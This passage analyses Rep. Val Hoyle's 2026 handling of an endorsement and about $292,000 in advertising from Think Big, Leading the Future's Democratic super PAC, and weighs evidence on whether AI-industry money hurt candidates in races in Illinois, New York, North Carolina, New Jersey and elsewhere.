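The wording is weak evidence of contact. Hoyle's "broader coalition" is close to the "broad coalition" in Josh Vlasto's statement, and her worry about the United States being left behind resembles his hope of winning "the race against China". But Axios had published Vlasto's statement on 8 May, so anyone in Hoyle's office could have borrowed from it without speaking to him. Members of Congress also often talk about competition with China.

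Alternatively, Hoyle may have wanted to keep the advertising. When Transformer published its article, Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democrats, had already disclosed $292,419 in spending to support her. The total was the same on 1 December, so the network did not reward her friendlier statement with more money, and it had little or nothing left to withhold in the primary.

Hoyle could not have known that in May. She may have been thinking about the general election, or about how the network treated candidates it disliked. By mid-February, the network had reported spending about $1.2 million on the primary in which it opposed Alex Bores, according to Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone threatened Hoyle, but a member of Congress wouldn't need a threat to see the risk of insulting a group that could spend that much.

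If someone from the network did call Hoyle's office, they could safely have discussed AI policy with her staff, but not what her campaign needed. Anyone who signs the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, the form super PACs use to disclose such spending, must certify under penalty of perjury that the committee did not act in cooperation or consultation with a candidate. Vlasto signed Think Big's February report.

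### "Did not seek out the endorsement"

Walrod also told Transformer that the endorsement came after Hoyle filled out a candidate questionnaire from Build American AI, the network's non-profit. This is in some tension with his claim that she did not seek the endorsement, but both can be true. Interest groups send questionnaires to many candidates, and a campaign may return them routinely or because it fears antagonizing a group by not replying.

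Still, groups often use these forms to decide whom to support, and experienced campaigns know this. Returning one makes a candidate easier to endorse, even though it is not a request for an endorsement. Walrod's statement that Hoyle does not "actively" seek support from such groups does not rule this out.

How misleading his claim was depends on the form's wording. If the form stated that Leading the Future would use the answers to choose whom to endorse, "did not seek" is hard to justify. If it named only Build American AI and asked only about policy, Hoyle's staff might not have connected it with a super PAC. Transformer does not give the questions, her answers or the date she returned the form.

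Nothing contradicts Walrod's other claim, that Hoyle did not know about the endorsement until the group announced it. A super PAC that plans to advertise independently has a good reason to limit its dealings with the campaign, although an organisation would usually want to know beforehand that a candidate will welcome its support, to avoid a public rebuff. The confusion in Hoyle's office also makes more sense if the announcement came as a surprise.

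Walrod's more general claim, that Hoyle does not actively seek support from people outside her district, is hard to believe. Her campaign committee, Val Hoyle for Congress, reported donations in April from people in Houston, New York and Washington. Some may have given without being asked, but members of Congress routinely raise money far from home. The committee had also taken $514,627 from PACs and other political committees since the election cycle began, almost half of all its contributions. Walrod made an exception for groups that advance the common good, which would presumably include the unions among these donors, but whether all the others qualify is a matter of opinion.

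### When Think Big paid, and how much

On 8 May, the day of the endorsement, Think Big disclosed $275,555 in spending for Hoyle, according to Transformer. The super PAC disclosed another $16,864 within about a week, bringing the total to $292,419 by the time Transformer's article appeared.

If Think Big met the 24- or 48-hour reporting deadline, its advertising for Hoyle probably started between 6 and 8 May. It must have chosen her and prepared the advertisements before then, so the network almost certainly planned the endorsement and the advertising together, without waiting for her reaction.

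The totals look reliable. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its software collects new FEC filings every six hours and updates the figures whenever a committee amends a report. Citation Needed, which keeps a separate tally, gives a total one dollar lower and assigns all of it to the Democratic primary. Neither tally is an independent check on what Think Big bought, since the super PAC reports its own spending.

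Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page that lists the committee's spending by candidate, suggests that Hoyle was not a special priority. By December, Think Big had spent $1.12 million supporting Ritchie Torres and $638,280 supporting Rob Menendez, the two Democrats endorsed with her. Less than 2% of its $18.79 million in independent expenditures went toward supporting Hoyle. It spent between $288,000 and $295,000 on each of three other Democrats, Jeremy Moss, Yvette Clarke and Marilyn Strickland. Such similar sums look like a standard package that the network could buy for a friendly or promising candidate without studying the race closely.

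Think Big's spending was large relative to Hoyle's own campaign. Val Hoyle for Congress filed its last report before the primary on the evening of 7 May, hours before the endorsement. It had $492,717 in the bank on 29 April and had spent $55,686 on operations since 1 April. Think Big's spending equaled about three fifths of that cash and more than five times the campaign's operating spending over those four weeks. Her campaign may have spent much more in May, so it is not clear which paid for more advertising just before the primary.

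Hoyle could have afforded the advertisements herself, but because she didn't have to pay for them, she could save that money for the general election. Melissa Bird, the better-funded of Hoyle's primary opponents, raised about $64,800 in all, according to Citation Needed, less than a quarter of what Think Big alone spent for Hoyle.

### What the money bought

OPB reported that Think Big paid for digital advertising, text messages and a video. The video appeared to use clips that Hoyle's team had posted on her website during her 2022 campaign. A super PAC can use public footage like this without asking the candidate for anything. The age of the clips is weak evidence that the campaign was not helping, because a campaign that wanted to help could have supplied newer footage.

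The message had nothing to do with AI. Wieder quotes an advertisement that praises Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma" and "fighting for local jobs" and says she "doesn't back down", which could describe almost any Democrat. Wieder found that Leading the Future's network and the rival Public First network had both largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, with the Bores race the main exception.

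There was a practical reason to leave AI out of the advertising. The spending was meant to help elect people who might support the group's preferred laws, and voters in Eugene were more likely to be moved by jobs and drug prices than by a national framework for AI. Praising Hoyle's views on AI might also have reminded people who was paying for the advertising. As a result, most voters who saw it would not have known it was connected with AI unless they noticed Think Big's name and looked it up.

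It is harder to find out where the advertisements ran. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint in which the watchdog said that Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, had each reported paying virtually all their money to a single company. Each company appeared shortly after the super PAC it served, and the watchdog alleges that neither was a genuine, independent vendor. Think Big's February report on Bores lists both payments as going to Lantern Production Consultants, with a mailing address in Sparks, Nevada, and gives their purpose only as digital advertising and production.

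The complaint alleges a violation but does not establish one. Still, if Think Big paid for the Hoyle advertising in the same way, its FEC filings would not show how much went to online platforms and how much to text messages or consultants.

### "We have not received any money"

Walrod told Transformer that "we have not received any money from this PAC". He added that the PAC had not spent money on Hoyle "to our knowledge or based on public disclosure". "There's no finances to necessarily reject here," he said.

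The first claim is true. Think Big paid a vendor and gave nothing to the campaign. Apart from that spending, Citation Needed found no recorded support for Hoyle from AI companies or people associated with them. This is consistent with her September statement that she had not accepted money from AI companies.

The second claim is technically true, since "this PAC" meant Leading the Future and Think Big bought the advertising. But according to Transformer, Leading the Future supplied $24.5 million, or about 98%, of the $25.03 million that Think Big had raised by mid-October. It therefore makes little practical difference to a voter or a candidate which of the two paid for a text message.

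Public disclosures did not support Walrod either. Think Big's first report on Hoyle was very probably available by the time he spoke, and a search of FEC records for spending on her race would have found it. The link between the two committees was also public. Vlasto, whom Axios had just quoted as Leading the Future's co-leader, had signed a Think Big filing three months earlier.

Transformer suggests that Hoyle's team may have missed the connection. This is plausible, because the advertisements had to carry Think Big's name, which would mean little to someone who did not follow AI politics, and a search for spending by Leading the Future would have found nothing. But a campaign usually watches closely for outside advertising in the last two weeks of a primary, and over a quarter of a million dollars of it in one House district is hard to overlook. Walrod's qualification, "to our knowledge",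 is consistent either with carelessness or with choosing words that were accurate about one committee and avoided the other.

Monique DeSpain, Hoyle's Republican opponent, later claimed that Hoyle "has taken more than $275,000 from the big tech companies", according to Whole Community News' *DeSpain TV spot hits Hoyle on data centers* (2026), which published material from DeSpain's campaign. Hoyle took none of that money, but she did benefit from it, which Walrod's answer left out.

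### What Hoyle could still have done

Think Big had given Val Hoyle for Congress no money, so Walrod was right that there was none to return, though the campaign had refunded $5,900 to ordinary PACs earlier in the cycle.

Hoyle could still have disavowed the support. In *COALITION LETTER* (2026), sent in April, The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations had urged Democrats in Congress to do so, including five whom Leading the Future had recently endorsed: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. None of the five had done so a month later, if Transformer was right that Hoyle would have been the first to distance herself. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign with more than 50 partner organisations, asks politicians to go further and pledge to reject Leading the Future.

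Hoyle could also have publicly asked Think Big to take down its ads. The super PAC might have ignored her, but it would have looked foolish advertising for a candidate who was asking it to stop, and it might have decided to spend the money elsewhere. A public request would also have been safer than a private one, because if her staff had called Think Big to discuss which ads to drop and which to keep, they would have risked turning independent spending into coordinated spending.

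Critics could fairly have said that either step would have involved little sacrifice, because Think Big had already reported most of its spending by the time Transformer asked, and Hoyle would have kept any benefit from it. A disavowal would still have shown voters that she did not want the group's help, and might have made her less likely to receive more of it in the autumn.

Without rejecting anyone, she could also have said that Leading the Future was free to support her, that she had opposed preemption in November, and that she would vote against any federal law that removed state protections without replacing them with something stronger. That would have fit her argument that workers need a voice in talks with industry, and it would have told the group and her constituents what she intended to do in office.

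## Whether AI-industry money had become a liability for candidates

Transformer listed Hoyle's hesitation alongside five other races in which AI money had caused trouble for candidates, and suggested that such money was becoming toxic. There is little evidence that it cost candidates votes in those races, and only lost votes would make it a liability on election day. People can dislike AI without caring who pays for a candidate's advertising. They can also resent outside money in general, whether it comes from AI investors, crypto firms or pro-Israel groups. Even voters who dislike both AI and outside money may still vote for the candidate who benefits, because they prefer her on health care or never find out who paid.

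### Illinois

Think Big spent $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, in the Democratic primary for Illinois's 2nd District on 17 March. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, beat him 40% to 29% with nearly 90% of ballots counted, according to WTTW's *Donna Miller Declared Winner in Crowded 2nd Congressional District Democratic Primary*.

Jackson had other problems, including his 2013 guilty plea in a fraud scandal (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). Miller also had far more outside help. ArcaMax reported that a super PAC her opponents described as a shell for the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent $4.4 million on her, and that the other candidates attacked her for it throughout the campaign. She won anyway, so dislike of outside money did not decide the race.

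Robert Peters, who finished third, complained that AI, crypto and AIPAC groups were all spending millions to stop him. Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* also notes that Jackson had published an opinion piece about the benefits of AI in January, shortly before the money arrived. A voter who disliked AI could have held the piece against Jackson without knowing about Think Big.

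Brown reported for the Associated Press that Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1 million attacking Jackson. But Transformer's tracker, which draws on FEC filings, shows no AI super PAC spending against him, and it is probably right. If Brown is right, there is even less reason to blame Jackson's defeat on his own backers.

On the same night, Melissa Bean won the primary in the 8th District with $1.1 million in support from Think Big, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. She, too, had millions from an AIPAC-related group. Crypto money did worse than AI money. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House primary, and both candidates won. The Illinois results don't support Transformer's earlier argument that AI money meets more resistance than crypto money.

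The state legislative races look more damaging at first. Making Our Tomorrow, a state PAC that Meta funds, spent about $750,000 across four races. Three of its candidates, Jamie Andrade, Aja Kearney and Adam Braun, lost. The fourth, Paul Kendrick, won his nomination for the Illinois House, but he told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want the PAC's support.

But all three losing candidates also had support from a PAC backed by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel. Braun's opponent Demi Palecek attacked him over both sources of support, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun*, and her campaign called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a "MAGA billionaire". Her complaint was more about gambling and Trump-friendly wealth than about AI. Kendrick's refusal is good evidence that he thought Meta's help might hurt him, but four races are too few to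 tell whether he was right.

### New York's 12th District

In Manhattan, Leading the Future was attacking a candidate, Alex Bores. Transformer wrote in May that the attacks, together with the money safety groups were spending in reply, had helped him. On 23 June Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending for him vary, partly because they count different groups:

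- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for Public First.
- City & State (2026) cites a POLITICO tally of around $18 million, which includes a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs.

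On any of these figures, Bores's supporters comfortably outspent Leading the Future. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, according to Gothamist.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future's attacks on Bores had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

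Calvin may be right, but a rise in the polls has several possible causes. Candidates often become better known over a long campaign, and Bores had more than $13 million of friendly advertising. Much of that money probably came because Leading the Future had singled him out. If so, the attacks helped him by attracting donors, whether or not they offended voters. At the end of June, Public First announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers similarly attributed to anger at spending against candidates who favour regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

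Lasher also wanted to regulate AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Voters worried about AI, or tired of hearing from AI super PACs, could therefore comfortably vote for him.

Jack Schlossberg, who finished a distant third, had tried to make AI-industry money an issue by advertising that he took none from AI PACs. But Ron Conway, who funds one of Leading the Future's affiliates, had donated to his campaign.

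### Attacks on money from the safety side

Public First supports stricter rules for AI, but the candidates it backed faced much the same criticism. In North Carolina's 4th District, its Democratic super PAC supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. Her opponent, Nida Allam, made AI a large part of the final weeks of her campaign. Allam held an event against a proposed data centre in Apex and said Foushee's corporate backers were "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that they had joined the race. NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reported that Allam's last advertisement attacked Foushee over support from a PAC associated with Anthropic, whose technology the US military had used in its attack on Iran.

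The American Prospect reported that hundreds of residents had also asked the candidates, in a signed open letter, to oppose the data centre and reject super PAC money from the industry. This is the clearest case of constituents, rather than a rival or a national group, objecting to the money.

Foushee won by 49.18% to 48.22% in the unofficial count that Carolina Journal reported. The margin was so small that many factors could have decided the race, and the advertising may have saved her or the criticism of it may have nearly lost her the seat. Allam also campaigned against the war, the data centre and corporate influence in general, so even a clear defeat for Foushee would have been hard to attribute to AI money.

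Scott Wiener seems an unlikely target for this sort of attack. As a California state senator, he wrote SB 53, the transparency law for large AI companies, and Public First supported his campaign for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. In April, his opponent Saikat Chakrabarti criticized him over the law, saying that Wiener had worked with the AI lobby "to water down AI regulations in California" and that a huge super PAC was his reward, New India Abroad reported.

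Wiener and Connie Chan advanced to the November election, eliminating Chakrabarti, because only two candidates advance from a California primary. By August Chan's campaign was using a similar line, and her spokesperson told 48 Hills (2026) that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". Public First evidently was not worried that its money would hurt Wiener, since it gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him, Hashim and Irwin reported.

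Some of the criticism of Wiener was about rich donors in general. The Intercept (2026) reported that he opposed two proposed wealth taxes, which matched the priorities of two top donors to a super PAC backing him. His opponents could add AI to their existing argument about billionaires, and they cared little that Public First and Leading the Future wanted different laws.

### The letter to five Democrats

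The letter of 15 April, which urged five House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, made a similar argument. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) wrote it with 13 other organisations, including Common Cause, Friends of the Earth US and several parents' groups.

The letter's first charge against Leading the Future was that "Donald Trump's biggest backers" paid for it. It then raised harm to children, energy prices and preemption, and also cited the technology industry's work for the immigration agency ICE. These were sensible arguments to put to Democrats, but a member who agreed with them would have been rejecting Trump's donors at least as much as the AI industry's. The letter also relied on polls that measured people's worries about AI but did not measure how they treat a candidate with AI backing.

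None of the five appears to have replied in public. One of them, Sam Liccardo, represents part of Silicon Valley. The Information reported that he had been steering small amounts of tech money to fellow Democrats because he thought voters would mind less if the donations were not billionaire-sized. If he is right, the size of Leading the Future's donations is a bigger problem than the industry they come from.

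### How much voters cared about AI

AI was unpopular with voters by the spring of 2026. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, in which 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt American jobs and 21% thought it helped them.

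People who dislike something don't necessarily vote on it. Transformer relied on Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, for its claim that AI was rising among voters' priorities faster than any other issue. The claim is accurate but omits that AI started low. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, even after it had risen the most of any issue over the past year. Rogelberg gives the sample as more than 6,000 people, though that figure may be for other questions in the same slides.

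A second set of slides, which the firm prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranks AI 30th out of 40 on the question "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" The firm used a method called maxdiff, in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, and analysts combine the answers into one ranking. Maxdiff works well for ordering a long list, but it doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over a low-ranked issue.

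AI was even less prominent in answers to an open-ended question. RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters between 23 and 26 February to say in a few words "what you consider to be the most important political issue right now". In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), 31% of the answers were about the economy and 17% about immigration. AI is not on the list, which goes down to climate at 1%, although some people may have mentioned it in the 5% of "other" answers or as part of a worry about the economy.

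*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the first Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document because its last slide is about which messages raise support for Democrats. That is a fair description of the report's purpose and a reason for caution about the questions on tech profits and job losses, some of which ask people to choose between two loaded statements. The ranking is less open to this objection, because a firm that wanted to exaggerate the importance of AI would be unlikely to put it 29th.

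### Whether the money changed votes

A POLITICO poll from April was the closest thing to a direct test before Hoyle's exchange with Transformer. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) published it in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* on 3 May, five days before the endorsement. Public First, a polling firm with no connection to the PAC network of the same name, ran the poll.

The poll asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different groups. They were much less likely to pick a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules on AI and tech companies. The fuller text in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) gives no percentages for these choices.

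The result is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the money, because the question told people what each group wanted. Someone who favours strict rules would prefer the candidate whose backers want them, and might do so even if no money were involved. A test of the money would keep the candidate's policies the same and change only the funder. Leading the Future would also dispute the label, since it says it wants a national framework, not looser rules.

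Outside a poll, voters rarely get such a clear description. Only 9% of people in the same poll had heard of Leading the Future, against 48% for the National Rifle Association. Asked which interest was spending the most on the midterms, 29% wrongly chose oil and gas, the most common answer. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told POLITICO that "a lot of people don't judge" the money until they know where it comes from. Most of the Oregon voters Think Big was texting that month had probably never heard of its parent group.

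The poll also found that 41% of respondents thought special interest groups had too much influence over US politics, while 23% said they had the right amount and 12% too little. A candidate who attacks AI money can appeal to people who resent special interests, even if they have no strong view of AI.

Blue Rose Research tried to measure persuasion in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) by testing messages for candidates for governor. A promise to keep people in charge of decisions about healthcare, jobs and legal rights raised support by 1.9 percentage points. A message about standing up to Trump "and his billionaire donors" over data centres raised it by 0.6 points, which put it in the bottom third of the messages tested. The firm concluded that themes such as fairness and corruption worked less well than practical protections. None of the published examples mentioned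 an AI super PAC, but the results give little reason to think that attacking Hoyle's donors would have moved many votes.

Other surveys rely on what people say they would do. The Institute for Family Studies, a family policy group that has campaigned against preemption, found that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over their position on AI. People can easily say this when they aren't choosing between actual candidates, each with a party and a record. By October pollsters were also asking about the money, and Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that voters thought worse of AI money than of AIPAC's. Public feeling had hardened by then, so that finding can't be assumed to hold for May.

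By 9 July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, two races were undecided, and only Jackson had lost, according to CNBC. None of the five Democrats who received the April letter had lost a primary. Public First's candidates had also lost only one of their 11 races, Bores's.

These records are less impressive than they look. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. An incumbent could lose several points over AI money and still be renominated easily, and the count of wins would not show it. The record does rule out a penalty large enough to defeat ordinary incumbents, the kind a member like Hoyle would have had most reason to fear.

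The advertising may also have won more votes than the backlash lost. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after an $877,000 campaign for his opponent, and told Wieder that he "got crushed". Losing candidates often blame money, and $877,000 is unlikely to account for that margin, but support from AI investors clearly did not stop his opponent from winning.

Attacking the industry didn't seem to hurt candidates much either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, denounced AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state Senate, despite White House pressure earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described candidates as "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone". In May, Hoyle had far more money than her opponent, who could barely afford to advertise,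 so accepting the endorsement was safe and turning it down probably would have been too.

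## The elections and Leading the Future's decline, May to December 2026

Hoyle won her primary easily on 19 May, six days after she posted her final statement about the endorsement. *Hoyle headed to rematch with GOP challenger DeSpain* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that, with about three quarters of the vote counted, she had 77.4% to Melissa Bird's 19.3% and Daniel Bahlen's 2.7%. She led Bird by about 37,000 votes. If another tenth of her supporters had switched to Bird because of the endorsement, she would still have won by more than two to one.

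Maldonado reported the result without mentioning AI or the endorsement. Hoyle did not mention them either in her campaign's *Rep. Val Hoyle Wins OR-4 Primary* (2026). She said the November election would decide whether Democrats could protect free elections, abortion rights, workers and immigrants.

### Hoyle's rematch with DeSpain

On election night in November, Hoyle led Monique DeSpain 54% to 43%, with 3% for the Green candidate, Justin Filip, according to OPB's *Democratic incumbent Val Hoyle ahead in race* (2026). Her preliminary lead of 11 points was larger than her final margin of just under eight points over DeSpain in 2024. The Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive races are, listed the district as solidly Democratic this time, although the district had looked like a toss-up in earlier elections.

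DeSpain's campaign had used the AI money against Hoyle, but OPB's election-night summary of its attacks does not mention it. OPB reported that DeSpain called Hoyle corrupt and a career politician, and pointed to Hoyle's stock trading disclosures and to La Mota, a scandal-hit cannabis company that had donated to Hoyle when she was labor commissioner. Hoyle replied that DeSpain was distracting voters from DeSpain's own policies and inexperience, and that a vote for DeSpain was a vote for Trump.

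The AI money fit DeSpain's argument about corruption, as it had fit Bird's argument about corporate PACs, but it was one of several examples and probably not the most memorable. The money may still have hurt Hoyle. Democrats did well across the country that night, so she could have lost a point or two because of it and still improved on 2024.

### What Hoyle said later

After May, Hoyle said more about AI legislation than about the endorsement. In her September interview, she called for federal legislation but did not repeat her friendly explanation of why Leading the Future had chosen her.

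Policy Soup, a site that collects politicians' posts, also lists an undated post by Hoyle about working with the AFL-CIO on "clear guardrails" for AI. In it, she urges Congress not to "let big tech corporations dictate the rules" and asks for workers to have a seat at the table. The post links to a Guardian article of 12 May, so it may date from the same week as her exchange with Transformer. If so, she was noticeably harder on the industry when writing about unions than when explaining the endorsement. The two positions are compatible, since she could want companies in the discussion without letting them write the law. She does not say in the post or in her statements to Transformer whether a federal law should replace state laws.

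### Torres

Ritchie Torres won his primary on 23 June with more than 23,000 votes, over 70% of the total, according to the Bronx Times' *'Tonight, the people of the Bronx have spoken'*. In November he was among the New York City Democrats who "cruised to easy victories", according to *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (Campbell, 2026).

Israel dominated the primary, and AI money was a minor issue by comparison. Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Ritchie Torres (D) defeated Michael Blake (D) and Jose Vega (D)* quotes a USA Today reporter who wrote that Blake was building his platform on Torres's support for Israel. Blake also stressed the cost of living. Torres's win surprised some observers because of his support for Israel. City & State's *How Ritchie Torres, diehard Israel supporter, easily survived a brutal primary cycle* (2026) noted that two of his House colleagues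 had just lost their seats to challengers critical of Israel.

Citation Needed reports that Think Big spent $1,116,688 on Torres across the primary and the general election, nearly four times what it spent on Hoyle. Transformer's page for New York showed $982,690 before the primary. Some of the difference is later spending, but Transformer also lists $68,039 in support for Torres under the 25th District, where Representative Joseph Morelle was running, probably because a filing gave the wrong district number. Adding up the money by district therefore gives too low a figure for Torres.

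### Menendez

Rob Menendez's 2 June primary is the best test of the three, because his opponent made the AI money an issue and local reporters covered it. In the week of 21 May, Think Big reported spending $661,899 in support of Menendez, according to the New Jersey Globe article *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big* (Fox, 2026). His opponent, the former Jersey City school board president Mussab Ali, accused him of "inviting MAGA-aligned dark money forces to bail him out" and noted the donors' ties to President Trump's political operation.

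It wasn't clear that Menendez needed the help. In March he had said that he would beat Ali "handily" without outside groups. His seat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has some jurisdiction over AI policy, may explain why Think Big spent more than twice as much on him as on Hoyle. He was also running an advertisement that blamed AI data centres for high prices. Fox (2026), in *Outside groups have spent more than $12 million*, remarked that this evidently hadn't bothered the super PAC. The group had similarly overlooked his opposition to preemption in its May endorsements.

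Unlike Hoyle's office, the Menendez campaign stuck to one answer. His campaign manager, Ryan Eustace, told Fox that Menendez had led legislation to hold AI companies accountable and that he "has no responsibility for what an independent expenditure does". Eustace neither rejected the support nor tried to explain Leading the Future's motives. The answer was legally correct and left Menendez free to keep criticising the industry.

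Menendez beat Ali 69% to 31% (Fox, 2026, *Menendez beats Ali in NJ-8, boosting his political standing*). Two years earlier he had beaten a stronger opponent, Ravi Bhalla, by only 52% to 38%. Fox concluded that Ali had tried to make an issue of the AI and crypto money "to no avail" (2026, *How three Democratic incumbents fared in 2026's primary races*). Menendez even carried Jersey City and Hoboken, the progressive parts of the district that had voted heavily for Bhalla.

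Ali, however, was a weak messenger for the attack on AI money. He raised about $227,000 to Menendez's $1.55 million, according to Citation Needed, and well-known progressives stayed out of the race. Menendez also had endorsements from Senator Andy Kim and the mayor of Hoboken, and had won credit for visiting an immigrant detention centre. The attack failed in this race, but Ali could not afford to put it in front of many voters.

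Republicans had no candidate on the November ballot after a problem with their petition. Local party leaders backed Aristotle Eliopoulos, a registered Republican running as an independent. The district was so Democratic that the primary had effectively decided who would hold the seat.

Published figures for Think Big's spending on Menendez range from $638,280 in Transformer's tracker to about $662,000 in Citation Needed's. Fox's later article gives $649,899. Committees amend their reports, so these tallies may have used different versions.

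### The pledge campaign

QuitGPT, which began as a boycott of ChatGPT, tried to make it harder for Democrats to stay quiet about support from Leading the Future (LTF). It said there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic", and its campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, asked politicians to pledge to reject LTF. Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United were among the organisations behind the pledge.

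Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York signed the pledge. Markey said that Congress would not find the will to regulate AI unless Democrats refused "every penny" from the group and "the MAGA tech oligarchs who fund it". In practice, signers promise to disown the group's support in public.

The pledge would be most informative if a candidate signed it while Think Big was paying for advertisements supporting them. A committed critic of the industry gives up little by signing, and doing so can help their campaign. Angela Gonzales-Torres, who signed, was challenging Representative Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles. Leading the Future had endorsed Gomez, so signing gave her a simple way to contrast herself with him.

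QuitGPT also overstated its case. It called Leading the Future a super PAC built by "ChatGPT & Palantir", although neither OpenAI nor Palantir is a recorded donor. It also said the PAC's main goal was to destroy AI regulation "by any means". That description does not fit the PAC's support for a national framework and the weakened RAISE Act, even if those measures would require little of developers.

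### Guardrails Alliance

In October, candidates backed by Leading the Future began to face attack ads as well as criticism. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules and has recruited technology workers, had announced it would spend $1.2 million against three of them. The three were Gomez and two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. These were Guardrails Alliance's first ad purchases for a general election. Hashim and Irwin reported that Guardrails Alliance had disclosed another $1.65 million in donations in mid-October.

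It also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina's 1st District, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her primary. She lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The other three races were still too close to call the morning after the election.

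Gomez's race most resembled Hoyle's, since he was also a Democratic incumbent endorsed by Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project's letter in April had urged him to disavow the endorsement. By November he was in a close race against Gonzales-Torres, an opponent from his left who had promised to reject the group. Gonzales-Torres was also a democratic socialist in a year when such candidates did well in several cities, so the AI money may have had little to do with how close the race was.

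Still, Guardrails Alliance had made it riskier for candidates to accept Leading the Future's help. In May, a Democrat who did so could expect some awkward questions from reporters, but by October a candidate in a competitive district could expect several hundred thousand dollars of opposing advertisements. A few donors could pay for these attacks regardless of how many voters cared about AI money.

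### The donors

Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Its lead committee had gone without significant new money for much longer. In early December, Citation Needed still put the committee's fundraising at $75.1 million, the amount it had raised by the end of March.

At the end of September, news emerged that Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from OpenAI's staff, who had more direct influence over him than voters did. Citation Needed still lists the $25 million that he and Anna Brockman gave in September 2025, so he seems to have withdrawn a second sum of the same size. Hashim and Irwin wrote that Transformer's coverage had reportedly helped to provoke the staff.

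Ron Conway also had second thoughts. Jay Carney, who works for him, said in October that Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future. Conway's recorded contribution was $500,000, less than 1% of the network's money, but he was one of its few prominent Democratic donors. The network would find it harder to present itself as bipartisan without them.

Hashim and Irwin blamed the group for courting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves. The spending figures partly support this. By Citation Needed's count, half of the network's $37.6 million in independent expenditures supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed a Democrat, Alex Bores. None of it opposed a Republican. But the money spent against Bores was in a Democratic primary, where it could not help Republicans win the seat.

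OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seemed to have lost faith in the approach. Stan reported that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How much money was left

Stan, relaying a WIRED report, wrote that Leading the Future ended the election cycle with just over $20 million. That is about a fifth of the $100 million or more it announced at its launch, but the super PACs never reported raising that much, so the comparison exaggerates the fall.

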